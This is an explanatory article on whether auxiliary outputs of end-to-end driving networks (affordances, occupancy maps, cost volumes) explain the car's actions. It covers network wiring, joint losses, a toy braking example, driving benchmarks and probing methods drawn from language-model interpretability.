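# Intermediate outputs in end-to-end driving networks, and whether they explain the car's actions

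## Driving networks that report more than a trajectory

In autonomous driving, an end-to-end policy is a neural network trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned trajectory or a control command. Many of these networks also produce intermediate outputs, such as the distance to the car ahead, a map of where traffic will be in three seconds, or a score for each path the car might take. Developers often present these outputs as showing what the network represents and why the car acts as it does. That interpretation rests on a testable assumption about how the outputs relate to the driving.

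### Separate stages, and what merging them cost

The older approach is modular design, in which engineers build the driving software from separate stages. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into perception (finding obstacles, signs and the car's own position), planning and prediction (choosing a path and forecasting what other road users will do), and control (following the path). Real systems split the work further. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) reports that Stanley, the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, ran about thirty modules in six layers.

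Suppose a car slows as a pedestrian walks towards a crossing ahead. In a modular car, the perception stage records a box labelled "pedestrian", the prediction stage records the pedestrian's likely path across the road, and the planner picks a lower speed because of that path. If the car had not slowed, an engineer could have checked each record in turn to find the mistake, perhaps a missed detection or a bad forecast.

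The fixed records lose information, because a box holds only what its designers chose to include and later stages cannot recover the rest. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a hidden car at night whose headlights reflect off other objects. A network reading raw images could learn to use the reflection, but a list of boxes has no entry for it. The stages can also have conflicting goals, since a detector tuned to find every object equally well uses some of its capacity on distant parked cars that hardly matter to the plan.

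End-to-end training removes the fixed records. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a nine-layer network to map the image from one front camera straight to a steering command. They had collected about 72 hours of human driving. On a typical trip in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns between roads. The team designed the early layers to extract features and the last three to act as a controller, but noted that the two jobs can't be cleanly separated when the whole network is trained together. No part of the network has to record that it detected a pedestrian, so an engineer investigating a failure can't rely on finding such a record. Tampuu and colleagues judged that having so few intermediate outputs can make it difficult or even impossible to work out why such a model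 misbehaves.

### From camera image to trajectory

Current networks are larger than Bojarski's but follow a common plan. The plan is clearest in BEV-Planner, a deliberately minimal baseline that Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) built in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*

The backbone, the shared early part of the network, first converts the camera images into features (arrays of learned numbers). The network then rearranges these into bird's-eye-view (BEV) features, a top-down grid of 128 by 128 cells with a range of around 50 metres, and joins this grid to those from the four previous timesteps. Whatever the cameras captured of the pedestrian is now stored as numbers in a few cells near the kerb, and none of the grid's cells has a label.

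The planner, the part that produces the trajectory, starts from a query. A query is a vector inside the network that stands for one thing, in this case the car's own plan. Li and colleagues write the whole step as

$$\tau = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{attn}(q=Q,\; k=B,\; v=B)),$$

where $Q$ is the query, $B$ the BEV features and $\tau$ the trajectory. The attention operation compares the query with every cell, gives each cell a weight, and adds up the cells' contents in proportion to those weights. A small network of fully connected layers (the MLP) turns the result into a series of future positions. More elaborate designs keep many queries at once. UniAD, the network that *Planning-Oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023) introduced, has queries for other road users and for map elements, and its forecasting module reads both along with the BEV features.

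BEV-Planner learns by imitation. For each recorded moment, training compares the network's trajectory with the one the human driver took and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. If the human slowed at the crossing, a full-speed plan incurs a large penalty. But the penalty doesn't depend on why the human slowed, so the network can reduce it by using any input feature that correlates with slowing.

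de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the danger with a braking scene of much the same kind. Two identical networks learn to drive from human recordings. One receives an image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training error. The masked network brakes for the pedestrian, while the other learns to brake when the light is on, which is useless once the network itself is driving. The example is hypothetical, but the authors point to a real counterpart in an earlier experiment in the video game GTA V. A network with access to the car's past positions predicted held-out human driving better than one without, then drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

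The same worry applies to ego status, meaning the car's own speed, acceleration and recent motion, which many end-to-end policies receive as an input. A car's current speed is an excellent guide to its speed a second later. Li and colleagues tested how much one published network, VAD, relied on ego status by feeding it blank camera images. Its object detection score fell to zero, yet the average gap between its planned positions and the human driver's grew only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they left the camera images intact and halved the speed input, the gap rose to 3.19 metres. The test data partly explains these results, since 73.9% of the recordings in nuScenes, the dataset they used, show a car driving straight on. An average over such data can also hide errors at critical moments, and the collision rate with blank images did rise, from 0.33% to 0.54%. Still, if a network plans nearly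 as well without camera images, its detections are unlikely to explain its plans.

More data does not necessarily stop a policy from learning shortcuts. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several that each needed a separate fix, and describes such shortcuts as a persistent risk of imitation learning. One is the "inertia problem", in which a policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

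### What affordances, occupancy and costs would show

Developers make a network report on the pedestrian by attaching an auxiliary head, an extra part that they train to output a specific quantity. These quantities fall into three broad kinds.

An affordance is a quantity that bears directly on what the car can do. In *DeepDriving* (2015), Chen, Seff and colleagues brought the idea to driving networks as a middle way between describing the entire scene and mapping an image directly to an action. Their network estimated a small number of indicators, enough for a simple controller to drive the car. Later work added indicators for hazards. In *Action-Based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020), the "pedestrian hazard" is one if a pedestrian is in the car's lane less than 10 metres ahead, and zero otherwise. *Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments*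 (2018) pairs a similar indicator with an emergency response that stops the car as quickly as possible. At the crossing, the pedestrian hazard is zero as long as the pedestrian is on the pavement, so if the car slows during that time, as a careful driver would, something else must account for the slowing.

Occupancy is the predicted probability that an area of road will be filled at a given future time. It would show the pedestrian sooner. The map for the present has a small bright patch at the kerb. In the maps for one, two and three seconds ahead, the patch moves out over the crossing, probably growing wider and fainter because the pedestrian might stop or hurry. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) used predicted occupancy like this as an explicit cost in choosing the car's path, so that the planner's costs would agree with its forecasts.

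Costs describe the car's own options. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (2021) uses a network to produce a cost volume, a grid over space and time that gives the cost of the car being at each place at each moment. The planner adds up the cost along each proposed trajectory and picks the one with the lowest total. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) does something similar from cameras alone, scoring a thousand template trajectories on a learned cost map. In the pedestrian scene, the crossing would have a high cost for the next few seconds and a low cost afterwards, so a trajectory that arrives late would have a lower total than one that arrives at full speed. A cost volume is the closest of the three outputs to the decision, but it lacks the information the other two supply about why a cost is high. The cause might be the pedestrian, a red light, or human drivers' tendency to slow at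 crossings whether or not anyone is there.

Designs also differ in how they connect these outputs to the action. Some give the planner only these outputs, some give it these outputs along with much other information, and some do not give it these outputs at all.

### Better features and human inspection

Developers tend to justify the extra outputs on grounds of both interpretability and performance. *Fully Unified Motion Planning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) criticizes early networks without such outputs as hard to interpret and optimize. *Planning-Oriented Autonomous Driving* likewise calls predicting only the trajectory inadequate for safety and interpretability, especially in busy city traffic.

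One argument for intermediate outputs is that they help train the network. A human trajectory covers only a thin strip of the space around the car, so it provides little information about the rest, and *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* reports that learning from it alone is slow and difficult. Labels for every vehicle and pedestrian give the backbone far more to learn from. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call auxiliary tasks one of the main reasons modern systems work.

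An auxiliary output can improve a network's driving without explaining the car's actions. Guan and colleagues distinguish auxiliary losses used only in training from outputs that stay visible while the car drives. A head of the first kind, whose output the planner never uses, may have greatly improved the backbone, but an engineer could delete it before deployment without changing any trajectory. Keeping it and displaying its output on a screen would not give it a role in the driving. Kuznietsov and colleagues make the general point in their definitions. They call a system explainable if its decision is accompanied by an additional output in the form of an explanation, and this output may not reflect the causal chain that produced the decision.

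Even the claim that predicting extra outputs improves a network's features depends on the driving metric. When Li and colleagues added a map-prediction task to BEV-Planner, the planner's average position error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres and its collision rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%, but the rate at which its plans hit the road's edge fell from 4.26% to 2.60%.

### Open-loop and closed-loop scores

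Those figures come from open-loop evaluation, which scores plans against recorded driving. The network proposes a trajectory for a recorded moment, and the recording then continues as the human drove. In closed-loop evaluation the plans move the car, in simulation or on the road, so errors add up. If a network fails to slow for the pedestrian, the car in a closed-loop test reaches the crossing at speed, whereas an open-loop test counts one bad plan and then presents the next frame, in which the human has already braked.

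Papers often report two open-loop measures. L2 error is the straight-line distance between the planned and the recorded position, usually at 1, 2 and 3 seconds ahead. Collision rate, as *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) defines it, is the fraction of test samples in which the planned trajectory hits another road user by a given time. A planner can score well on either measure for the wrong reasons. In Li and colleagues' comparison, a rule that continues straight at the current speed had an average L2 error of 0.83 metres, better than the 1.03 metres of UniAD without ego status. A small network that used ego status and a driving command, but no cameras, reached 0.35 metres.

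Newer open-loop scores check the plan against rules of safe driving. The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, use for the second version of the NAVSIM benchmark, has the form

$$\mathrm{EPDMS} = \prod_{m \in \text{penalties}} s_m \;\cdot\; \frac{\sum_{m \in \text{averaged}} w_m s_m}{\sum_{m \in \text{averaged}} w_m}.$$

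The penalties cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and disobeying traffic lights, and a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. The averaged terms are progress and time to collision, with weight 5 each, and lane keeping and two comfort terms, with weight 2 each. The network isn't penalized for breaking a rule if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. PDMS, an older related score, has fewer terms and no such exemption.

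Cao and colleagues also add a second stage to approximate some of what a closed-loop test would show. They render synthetic camera views from positions near where the human driver ended up after four seconds, have the network plan again from each, and give the most weight to the views closest to where its first plan ended. The final score is the product of the two stages, although some results use only the first. Other vehicles in this test react to the car, but pedestrians follow their recorded paths.

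Closed-loop results usually come from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Its Driving Score multiplies the percentage of each route completed by a penalty factor for every infraction, then averages over routes. The factor for hitting a pedestrian is 0.50, so a car that finishes its route but hits one person scores 50. Success Rate counts the routes completed in time without a violation. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (2026) notes that the benchmark reports speed relative to surrounding traffic separately, as Efficiency.

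Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared the two kinds of score across published methods. L2 error had no significant rank correlation with Driving Score (−0.36, over seven methods), whereas PDMS correlated strongly (0.90, over eight). These samples are very small, but Cao and colleagues found the same pattern with 83 planners in another simulator. Showing that an intermediate output lowers L2 error therefore does not show that it improves driving, and results in EPDMS or Driving Score deserve more weight.

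These scores measure behaviour, and a network can behave well for reasons its intermediate outputs do not show. Suppose the car slows for the pedestrian while its occupancy map correctly predicts that the crossing will be occupied. The planner may have relied on that forecast. But a network can hold information its planner does not use, so the planner may instead have responded to the painted stripes or to a speed that was already falling. The scores therefore leave open whether an output the network was trained to produce reflects the computation that determined the action.

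## Three ways to connect an intermediate output to the action

Part of that question can be answered without an experiment, by checking which parts of the network receive which numbers while the car drives. Changing an output cannot change the plan if no path leads from that output to the planner, but it usually will if everything the planner receives about the scene comes through that output.

### Side branch, planner input and bottleneck

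Let $x$ be the sensor data, $h$ the features that the backbone computes from it, $c$ an intermediate output such as the gap to the car ahead, and $\tau$ the trajectory. An arrow from $h$ to $c$ means the network computes $c$ from $h$. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) described the same three arrangements for image models that predict human-chosen "concepts", such as bone spurs on an x-ray, along with a final label.

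The test in each case is to change $c$ and hold everything else fixed. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) defines this kind of intervention as changing selected concepts before they reach the part of the model that predicts the label. How the change affects the label depends on the architecture.

In a side branch, $c \leftarrow h \rightarrow \tau$, the features $h$ produce both the intermediate output $c$ and the trajectory $\tau$, but $c$ does not feed into $\tau$. Editing $c$, or deleting the head that produces it, leaves the trajectory unchanged. *Multi-task Learning with Attention for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, by Ishihara, Kanervisto and colleagues, describes a network of this kind that classifies the traffic light ahead as red, yellow, green or absent. Its driving module receives image features, the car's speed and a navigation command, but not the classification. Changing "red" to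 "green" would therefore not affect the throttle or the brake, although the paper recommends the predictions to operators as an easy way to debug the model.

When the planner takes an intermediate output $c$ as input, the features $h$ can reach the trajectory $\tau$ by two routes, $h \rightarrow c \rightarrow \tau$ and $h \rightarrow \tau$. How much editing $c$ changes the plan depends on the trained weights, and the effect can be zero. The direct route may carry the same information as $c$. If an engineer then edits the reported gap, the planner receives the edited gap along with features that still encode the old one. Koh and colleagues give this as the reason it is impossible to cleanly intervene on a single concept in such a model. In many driving networks, the planner receives the vector from which the head computes $c$ instead of $c$ itself. Editing the displayed output then does not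 affect the plan, while editing the vector may change both the display and the plan.

In a bottleneck, $h$ affects $\tau$ only through $c$ ($h \rightarrow c \rightarrow \tau$). Two scenes with the same $c$ get the same plan, however different they look to the cameras. Editing $c$ changes the plan if the planner treats the old and new values differently, and deleting $c$ leaves the planner with no information about the scene. Driving systems rarely have a pure bottleneck, since the planner usually gets the car's speed and a route command separately. The indicators in *DeepDriving* come close, as does a cost volume when nothing else is used to rank the candidate paths.

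The choice of arrangement depends on more than accuracy. In Koh and colleagues' bird identification task, a model with the concepts on a side branch misclassified 16.2% of images, against 19.9% for the best bottleneck. On knee x-rays, the best bottlenecks did very slightly better. But only the bottlenecks let a user correct a concept and see the effect on the prediction.

### The joint loss and its gradients

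Developers usually train the planner and the auxiliary heads on a single loss,

$$L = L_{\text{plan}} + \sum_k \lambda_k L_k,$$

where $L_{\text{plan}}$ measures the error in the trajectory or control command, $L_k$ the error in the $k$-th auxiliary output, and $\lambda_k$ sets how much that error counts. Ishihara and colleagues add up four terms in this way, for control, traffic-light state, depth and segmentation (labelling each pixel by what it shows).

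Write $\theta$ for the backbone's weights, $\phi_k$ for those of the $k$-th head and $\psi$ for those of the planner. Training computes the gradient of $L$, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the loss, and then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. For side branches the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \psi} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{plan}}}{\partial \psi}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi_k} = \lambda_k \frac{\partial L_k}{\partial \phi_k}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \left( \frac{\partial L_{\text{plan}}}{\partial h} + \sum_k \lambda_k \frac{\partial L_k}{\partial h} \right) \frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}.$$

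The auxiliary losses contribute to the gradient for the backbone's weights but not for the planner's. Each training step therefore changes $h$ partly to improve the auxiliary outputs. At the next step the planner receives different features, produces a different trajectory, and adjusts its weights accordingly. So training a network without a side branch can change the plan a great deal, even though deleting the branch from a finished network cannot.

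*Rethinking Self-driving* (Li, Motoyoshi and colleagues, 2018) reports a large effect of the second kind. The researchers trained an encoder to produce segmentation and depth maps, froze it, and then trained a driving module on its internal features, not on the maps themselves. In a simulated town and weather that the network had not seen in training, it completed 78% of navigation tasks, compared with 20% for the same architecture trained on driving data alone.

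A loss used only in training can also make driving worse. In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) added a loss that pulled a driving network's features towards those of a second, frozen network. They removed the extra parts before testing, so every version had the same architecture when tested. A planner called TransFuser had an EPDMS of 83.6 without the added loss, 82.0 when the second network had random weights, and 89.0 when it was a pre-trained vision model.

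The same experiments suggest that the benefit of an auxiliary loss need not depend on which quantity it trains the network to predict. TransFuser scored 83.6 with its usual auxiliary losses for detecting road users and mapping the scene, and 82.6 without them. After Zhang and colleagues aligned its features with the best available vision model, it scored 89.3 with those losses and 89.1 without them, so the alignment supplied nearly all of the benefit the losses had provided.

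In a planner input or a bottleneck, the planning loss also flows back through the output, so the gradient for the head gains a second term:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi_k} = \lambda_k \frac{\partial L_k}{\partial \phi_k} + \frac{\partial L_{\text{plan}}}{\partial c_k}\,\frac{\partial c_k}{\partial \phi_k}.$$

If $\lambda_k$ is small, training can change $c_k$ to help the planner, even if $c_k$ no longer matches its label. Koh and colleagues saw this in an x-ray model with $\lambda = 0.01$. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made the final grade slightly less accurate. In models whose concepts matched their labels better, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a four-level scale.

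Developers can block some of these gradients without changing how the network is connected at run time. Li, Motoyoshi and colleagues froze the encoder to do this, and reported worse driving when they let the driving loss change it. Ishihara and colleagues trained everything at once and got about the same performance as with their own reimplementation of the frozen design. That reimplementation seemed at times to overfit the training town, and the two results leave it unclear which training scheme is better. In both networks, the reported maps are still side branches.

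### A toy network that reports the gap

A small example separates what the loss rewards from what the planner uses. Suppose the backbone supplies two features, the gap to the car ahead, $g$, in metres, and the car's recent braking, $r$, in metres per second squared. An auxiliary head reports the gap, so $\hat g = g$. The planner chooses how hard to brake next with a weighted sum,

$$b = w_g\, g + w_r\, r + w_0.$$

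The training data contain four moments, at gaps of 40, 30, 20 and 10 metres. The car's recent braking at these moments is 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the human driver then brakes at the same levels. This is fairly realistic, since a driver closing on another car has usually started to brake already. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard in such cases as a hidden confounder, a common cause of the driver's braking and the signal that accompanies it.

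Two sets of weights fit these data perfectly. One uses the gap, with $w_g = -0.1$, $w_r = 0$ and $w_0 = 4$, which gives $b = 4 - 0.1g$. The other continues the recent braking, with $w_g = 0$, $w_r = 1$ and $w_0 = 0$, which gives $b = r$. Both have a planning loss of zero. The head outputs the correct gap in both, so the auxiliary loss is also zero, and the total loss is the same for both sets of weights whatever the value of $\lambda$.

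More recordings with the same pattern would not help either. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that extra data can even make a policy drive worse if it treats an effect as a cause. The data would have to include moments when the usual link between the gap and the recent braking does not hold.

The gradients show how the reported gap can be accurate even when it is unused. With a squared-error loss $L_{\text{plan}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(b - b^*)^2$, where $b^*$ is the human's braking, the planning gradient on the gap feature is $(b - b^*)\,w_g$. For the second set of weights, $w_g$ is zero, so this gradient is zero whatever the braking error. The reported gap is accurate only because the auxiliary loss trains the backbone to encode it.

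Suppose another car cuts in and reduces the gap from 20 metres to 10, while recent braking is still 2. Both networks output 10 metres, so a passenger watching the display would see the same correct number in either car. But the network that uses the gap raises its braking from 2 to 3, while the one that uses recent braking stays at 2.

The cut-in changes both the feature and the report. If an engineer changes only the report, the three wirings behave differently. In the planner-input wiring, the planner receives $\hat g$ as well as $g$ and $r$. Since $\hat g$ and $g$ are identical throughout training, any split of the weight $-0.1$ between them fits the data equally well, and the table assumes an even split. In the bottleneck, the planner receives only $\hat g$, so $b = 4 - 0.1\hat g$ is the only fit. Braking starts at 2.0 in every row of the table.

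| Wiring | What the plan weights use | Braking after halving only the reported gap | Braking after halving the gap feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side branch | Gap | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Side branch | Recent braking | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Planner input | Reported gap and gap feature equally | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Planner input | Recent braking | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Bottleneck | Reported gap | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Editing the report doesn't show which side-branch network uses the gap. When the report is an input to the planner, editing it shows that the action depends on the gap, but reveals only half of that dependence, because the other half runs through the feature. Deleting the report is more complicated because another value has to replace the missing number. If the bottleneck's planner receives zero, it brakes at 4 in every scene, as if the cars were touching. If it receives the average training gap of 25 metres, it always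 brakes at 1.5.

Even the bottleneck leaves untested whether the report depends on the actual gap. Its head could compute the report from recent braking, as $\hat g = 40 - 10r$, and still be right at all four training moments. After the cut-in, it would keep reporting 20 metres and the car would keep braking at 2. Editing the report would still change the plan, because the plan depends on the report even though the report does not depend on the gap. Koh and colleagues intervene on a predicted value inside the model, not on the thing it describes, and they warn that a model relying on spurious correlations can score well on concept accuracy if the validation data are skewed.

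*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) makes a similar comparison with a full-sized network. Look froze UniAD and replaced only its planner, which attends to internal features. The sixteen hand-written replacements received UniAD's reported objects, forecasts, occupancy and drivable area, plus the car's motion and a navigation command. The reports were therefore a bottleneck, because the replacements had no other information about the scene. In one simulated scenario, UniAD's planner drove into a stationary car 20 metres ahead after four seconds, while the best replacement used UniAD's detection of that car to steer around it. Over 80 scenarios with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit it in 31 and the best replacement in 13.

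In those cases the network's intermediate outputs were good enough to avoid a crash that its learned planner did not. The comparison is less exact than the toy example, because the two cars' cameras record different images as soon as their paths diverge. It also gives no general reason to prefer a bottleneck, since seven of the sixteen replacements scored below UniAD's planner.

### Auxiliary supervision and auxiliary interfaces

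In their survey, Guan and colleagues use "auxiliary supervision" for losses applied only during training and "auxiliary interfaces" for outputs that stay visible while the car drives. Occupancy, map elements and written rationales can serve as interfaces. These interfaces help with debugging and safety monitoring, but they can slow the system down and may need calibration. Guan and colleagues ask authors to state which auxiliary signals they remove and which they keep.

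That would help, but it would not show whether a visible output affects the plan, because an interface can have any of the three wirings. The traffic-light classification in Ishihara's network is an interface if the operator can see it, but it is still a side branch. PARA-Drive, a network from NVIDIA, lets users switch such heads on for display or safety checks and off again to save time, without affecting its planner. A safety check could still give an output another route to the action. If a separate monitor stops the car whenever the reported gap falls below 5 metres, the reported gap explains the emergency stop but not the ordinary braking before it. Authors would need to state what receives each output they keep, and in what form.

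### How a figure can hide the wiring

Published diagrams often don't show which connection a network uses. Suppose a paper's diagram of the toy network has an arrow from a box marked "gap" to a box marked "planner". The same arrow could mean that the planner receives the reported number or that it receives the feature from which the head computes that number. In the first case, changing the number from 20 metres to 10 can change the braking. In the second, the same edit does not affect the braking.

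*PARA-Drive*, by Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, redraws three earlier networks, UniAD, VAD and OccNet, with different marks for internal features, final outputs, both together, and connections that exist only at test time. According to the paper, the planners in UniAD and VAD receive internal features from the perception heads, while OccNet's planner receives the heads' final outputs.

Connections that exist only at test time are especially easy to misread. The overview figure in *Planning-Oriented Autonomous Driving* shows UniAD as a single pipeline ending in the planner, but the predicted occupancy affects the plan only through a correction applied at test time, after the planner has finished. Deleting the occupancy map could therefore change where the car goes, even though the learned planner never receives it.

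## Information the network holds and information it uses

If a car slows at a crossing while a screen in the cabin shows a box around a pedestrian, a passenger will probably assume the car slowed because it detected the pedestrian. Whether the passenger is right depends on whether the planner used that detection.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that research on language models often conflates. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing, and it can have either quality without the other. Their example is a system with an extra component that is trained on human-written justifications and writes one for each decision. The component is rewarded for text that a person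 might have written, so its justifications tend to be plausible, but nothing in the training makes them faithful.

An auxiliary head is trained on labels that record where a pedestrian stood, not what the planner responded to. The box it outputs describes the street, and it becomes an explanation only when someone adds that the car slowed because of what the box shows. That explanation can be faithful even when the box is wrong. If the network misclassifies a shadow as a pedestrian and the car brakes because of that error, the box shows the actual cause of the braking.

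Comparing the boxes with correct labels therefore measures detection, not faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against judging faithfulness with such labels, because the labels reflect what people think a model should do. They also reject the idea that an explanation is faithful because it helps users perform better. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights, although the highlighted words played no part in the answer. A driving display could help a safety driver in the same way if its boxes happened to flicker whenever the planner was about to make a mistake.

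Since no simplified explanation captures everything a network does, the two authors prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. A display might be faithful enough when the car follows traffic on a motorway but not when it is at a crossing.

### From an accurate output to an explanation

The usual case for treating an auxiliary output as an explanation runs as follows:

1. The head's output is accurate.
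2. So the shared features contain the quantity.
3. The planner reads those features.
4. So the planner uses the quantity.
5. So the output explains the action.

Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, argue that a network containing a quantity does not show that it uses it. They accept that people can reasonably trust a network more if its features support good forecasts of other vehicles. But the planner may not have used those forecasts, because the causal link between the auxiliary predictions and the driving output is "not enforced". The joint loss has no term that penalizes the planner for ignoring a correct forecast.

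An explanation concerns one moment, and a head with high average accuracy on a test set can still be wrong at that moment.

Even when the output is right, the claim that the features "contain" the quantity can mean very little. Suppose the features hold the apparent height $s$ of the car ahead, in pixels. The head's own layers could turn this into a distance with the standard formula for a simple camera,

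$$g = \frac{fH}{s},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $H$ the real height of the car. With $f = 1000$ and $H = 1.5$ metres, a car 75 pixels high is 20 metres away, and one 150 pixels high is 10 metres away. The gap in metres exists only inside the head. The planner sits on another branch and may never compute it. The features contain the gap only in the sense that further computation could produce it, which is equally true of the camera image.

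A planner can also read features while ignoring part of them. Suppose its first layer computes $u = Wh$ from the features $h$. If a change $v$ in the features satisfies $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh,$$

and the plan stays the same. If $h$ has 256 numbers and $u$ has 64, at least 192 independent directions of change have no effect on the plan. A pedestrian whose presence shifts the features only along those directions could appear on the display and disappear again without affecting the trajectory. In the toy network, the planner that continued the recent braking ignored the gap in exactly this way.

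Attention weights show which cells of the bird's-eye-view grid the planner drew on most, but they don't establish that those cells affected its output, because later layers can discard what the attention step collected. Zablocki and colleagues cite experiments on language models in which randomly shuffling the attention weights usually left the output unchanged.

Finally, a planner may use a quantity only slightly. Suppose a car with a red light and a pedestrian ahead brakes at 3 metres per second squared, and would have braked at 2.8 for the red light alone. The pedestrian affected the action, but presenting the pedestrian as the reason for it would be mostly wrong.

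### When the pedestrian is missing from the display

Tampuu and colleagues suggest an inference in the opposite direction. If an auxiliary task such as object detection fails, the layers it shares with the driving task may have lacked the necessary information, and the driving task might have failed for the same reason.

If the shared features are the planner's only source of information and they contain nothing about the pedestrian, the planner cannot respond to the pedestrian. But a missed detection does not necessarily mean that the features lack this information. The head may have too few layers to recognize an unusual pose, or it may give the pedestrian a score of 0.28 when the display shows only boxes above 0.30. The planning loss can also train the backbone to encode things that no auxiliary label covers. Tampuu and colleagues say only that a failure "might suggest" missing information,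 which is reasonable as a hint about where to start debugging.

If a car displays a pedestrian but doesn't brake, the planner may have used the pedestrian's position and still planned to drive on, for example because the pedestrian was standing well back from the kerb. Or it may have ignored the pedestrian, much as UniAD's planner hit a stationary car that the network had detected. The argument from accuracy implies the first explanation. An engineer could test it by editing the camera images to move the pedestrian step by step into the road. If the plan never changes, the planner is probably ignoring the pedestrian. If the car starts to brake once the pedestrian leaves the kerb, the planner does use the position, and the original plan reflected where the pedestrian was standing.

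Suppose the display misses the pedestrian but the car brakes. By Tampuu and colleagues' inference, the planner probably lacked the information too, so something else must have caused the braking. But the features may have encoded the pedestrian, and only the head that produces the display may have failed. Erasing the pedestrian from the images would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the car no longer brakes, the planner was using information missing from the display, and an investigator who trusted the display would have looked for the cause in the wrong place.

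### Probes and control tasks

Researchers can test what information features contain without relying on the network's own heads. They freeze the network, record its features in many scenes and train a separate model, called a probe, to predict some quantity from them. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, $\hat z = a^\top h + b$, so it has little capacity to compute the quantity from other information. It would do poorly on the camera example, where recovering the gap requires a division. Because the network is frozen, training the probe doesn't make the features encode the quantity, whereas training an auxiliary head does.

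A more powerful probe may learn the task instead of revealing what the features hold. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a vector. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For comparison, they built a control task, in which every distinct word received a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such tags only by memorizing them. They define

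$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

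Auxiliary heads usually have several layers, so the same caution applies to their accuracy. A control task for driving would need to assign random labels to something that recurs, as words do in text. For example, an engineer could give each stretch of road in the recordings a random label and measure how well the head learns the labels.

Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a method that looked highly selective in other tests still scored 74.48% on random tags. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode the answers to a random task, since the random tags depend on the word's identity, which word vectors encode. The measure is still used, and a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), presents it as a baseline for judging probes.

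Even high selectivity shows only that a quantity can be decoded. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared language models trained on tasks that did or did not require a property such as verb tense. When only the training task differed, probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases. A driving network with an auxiliary loss is even more likely to hold a quantity that its planner does not use, as in the toy network.

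### Removing what a probe can read

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it from the features and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from the features and removed the directions it relied on. They repeated this with a new classifier on what was left each time, until no classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. The rest of the model then predicted words from the altered features. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

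Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. The table gives percentages.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
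| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The last row shows that a network can hold information without using it for its task, which matters for driving displays. A probe could find with 85% accuracy where phrases start, yet removing that information did not harm word prediction. Across all the properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of removal.

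The grammatical relation row is much less informative than it looks, because the procedure removed 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage.

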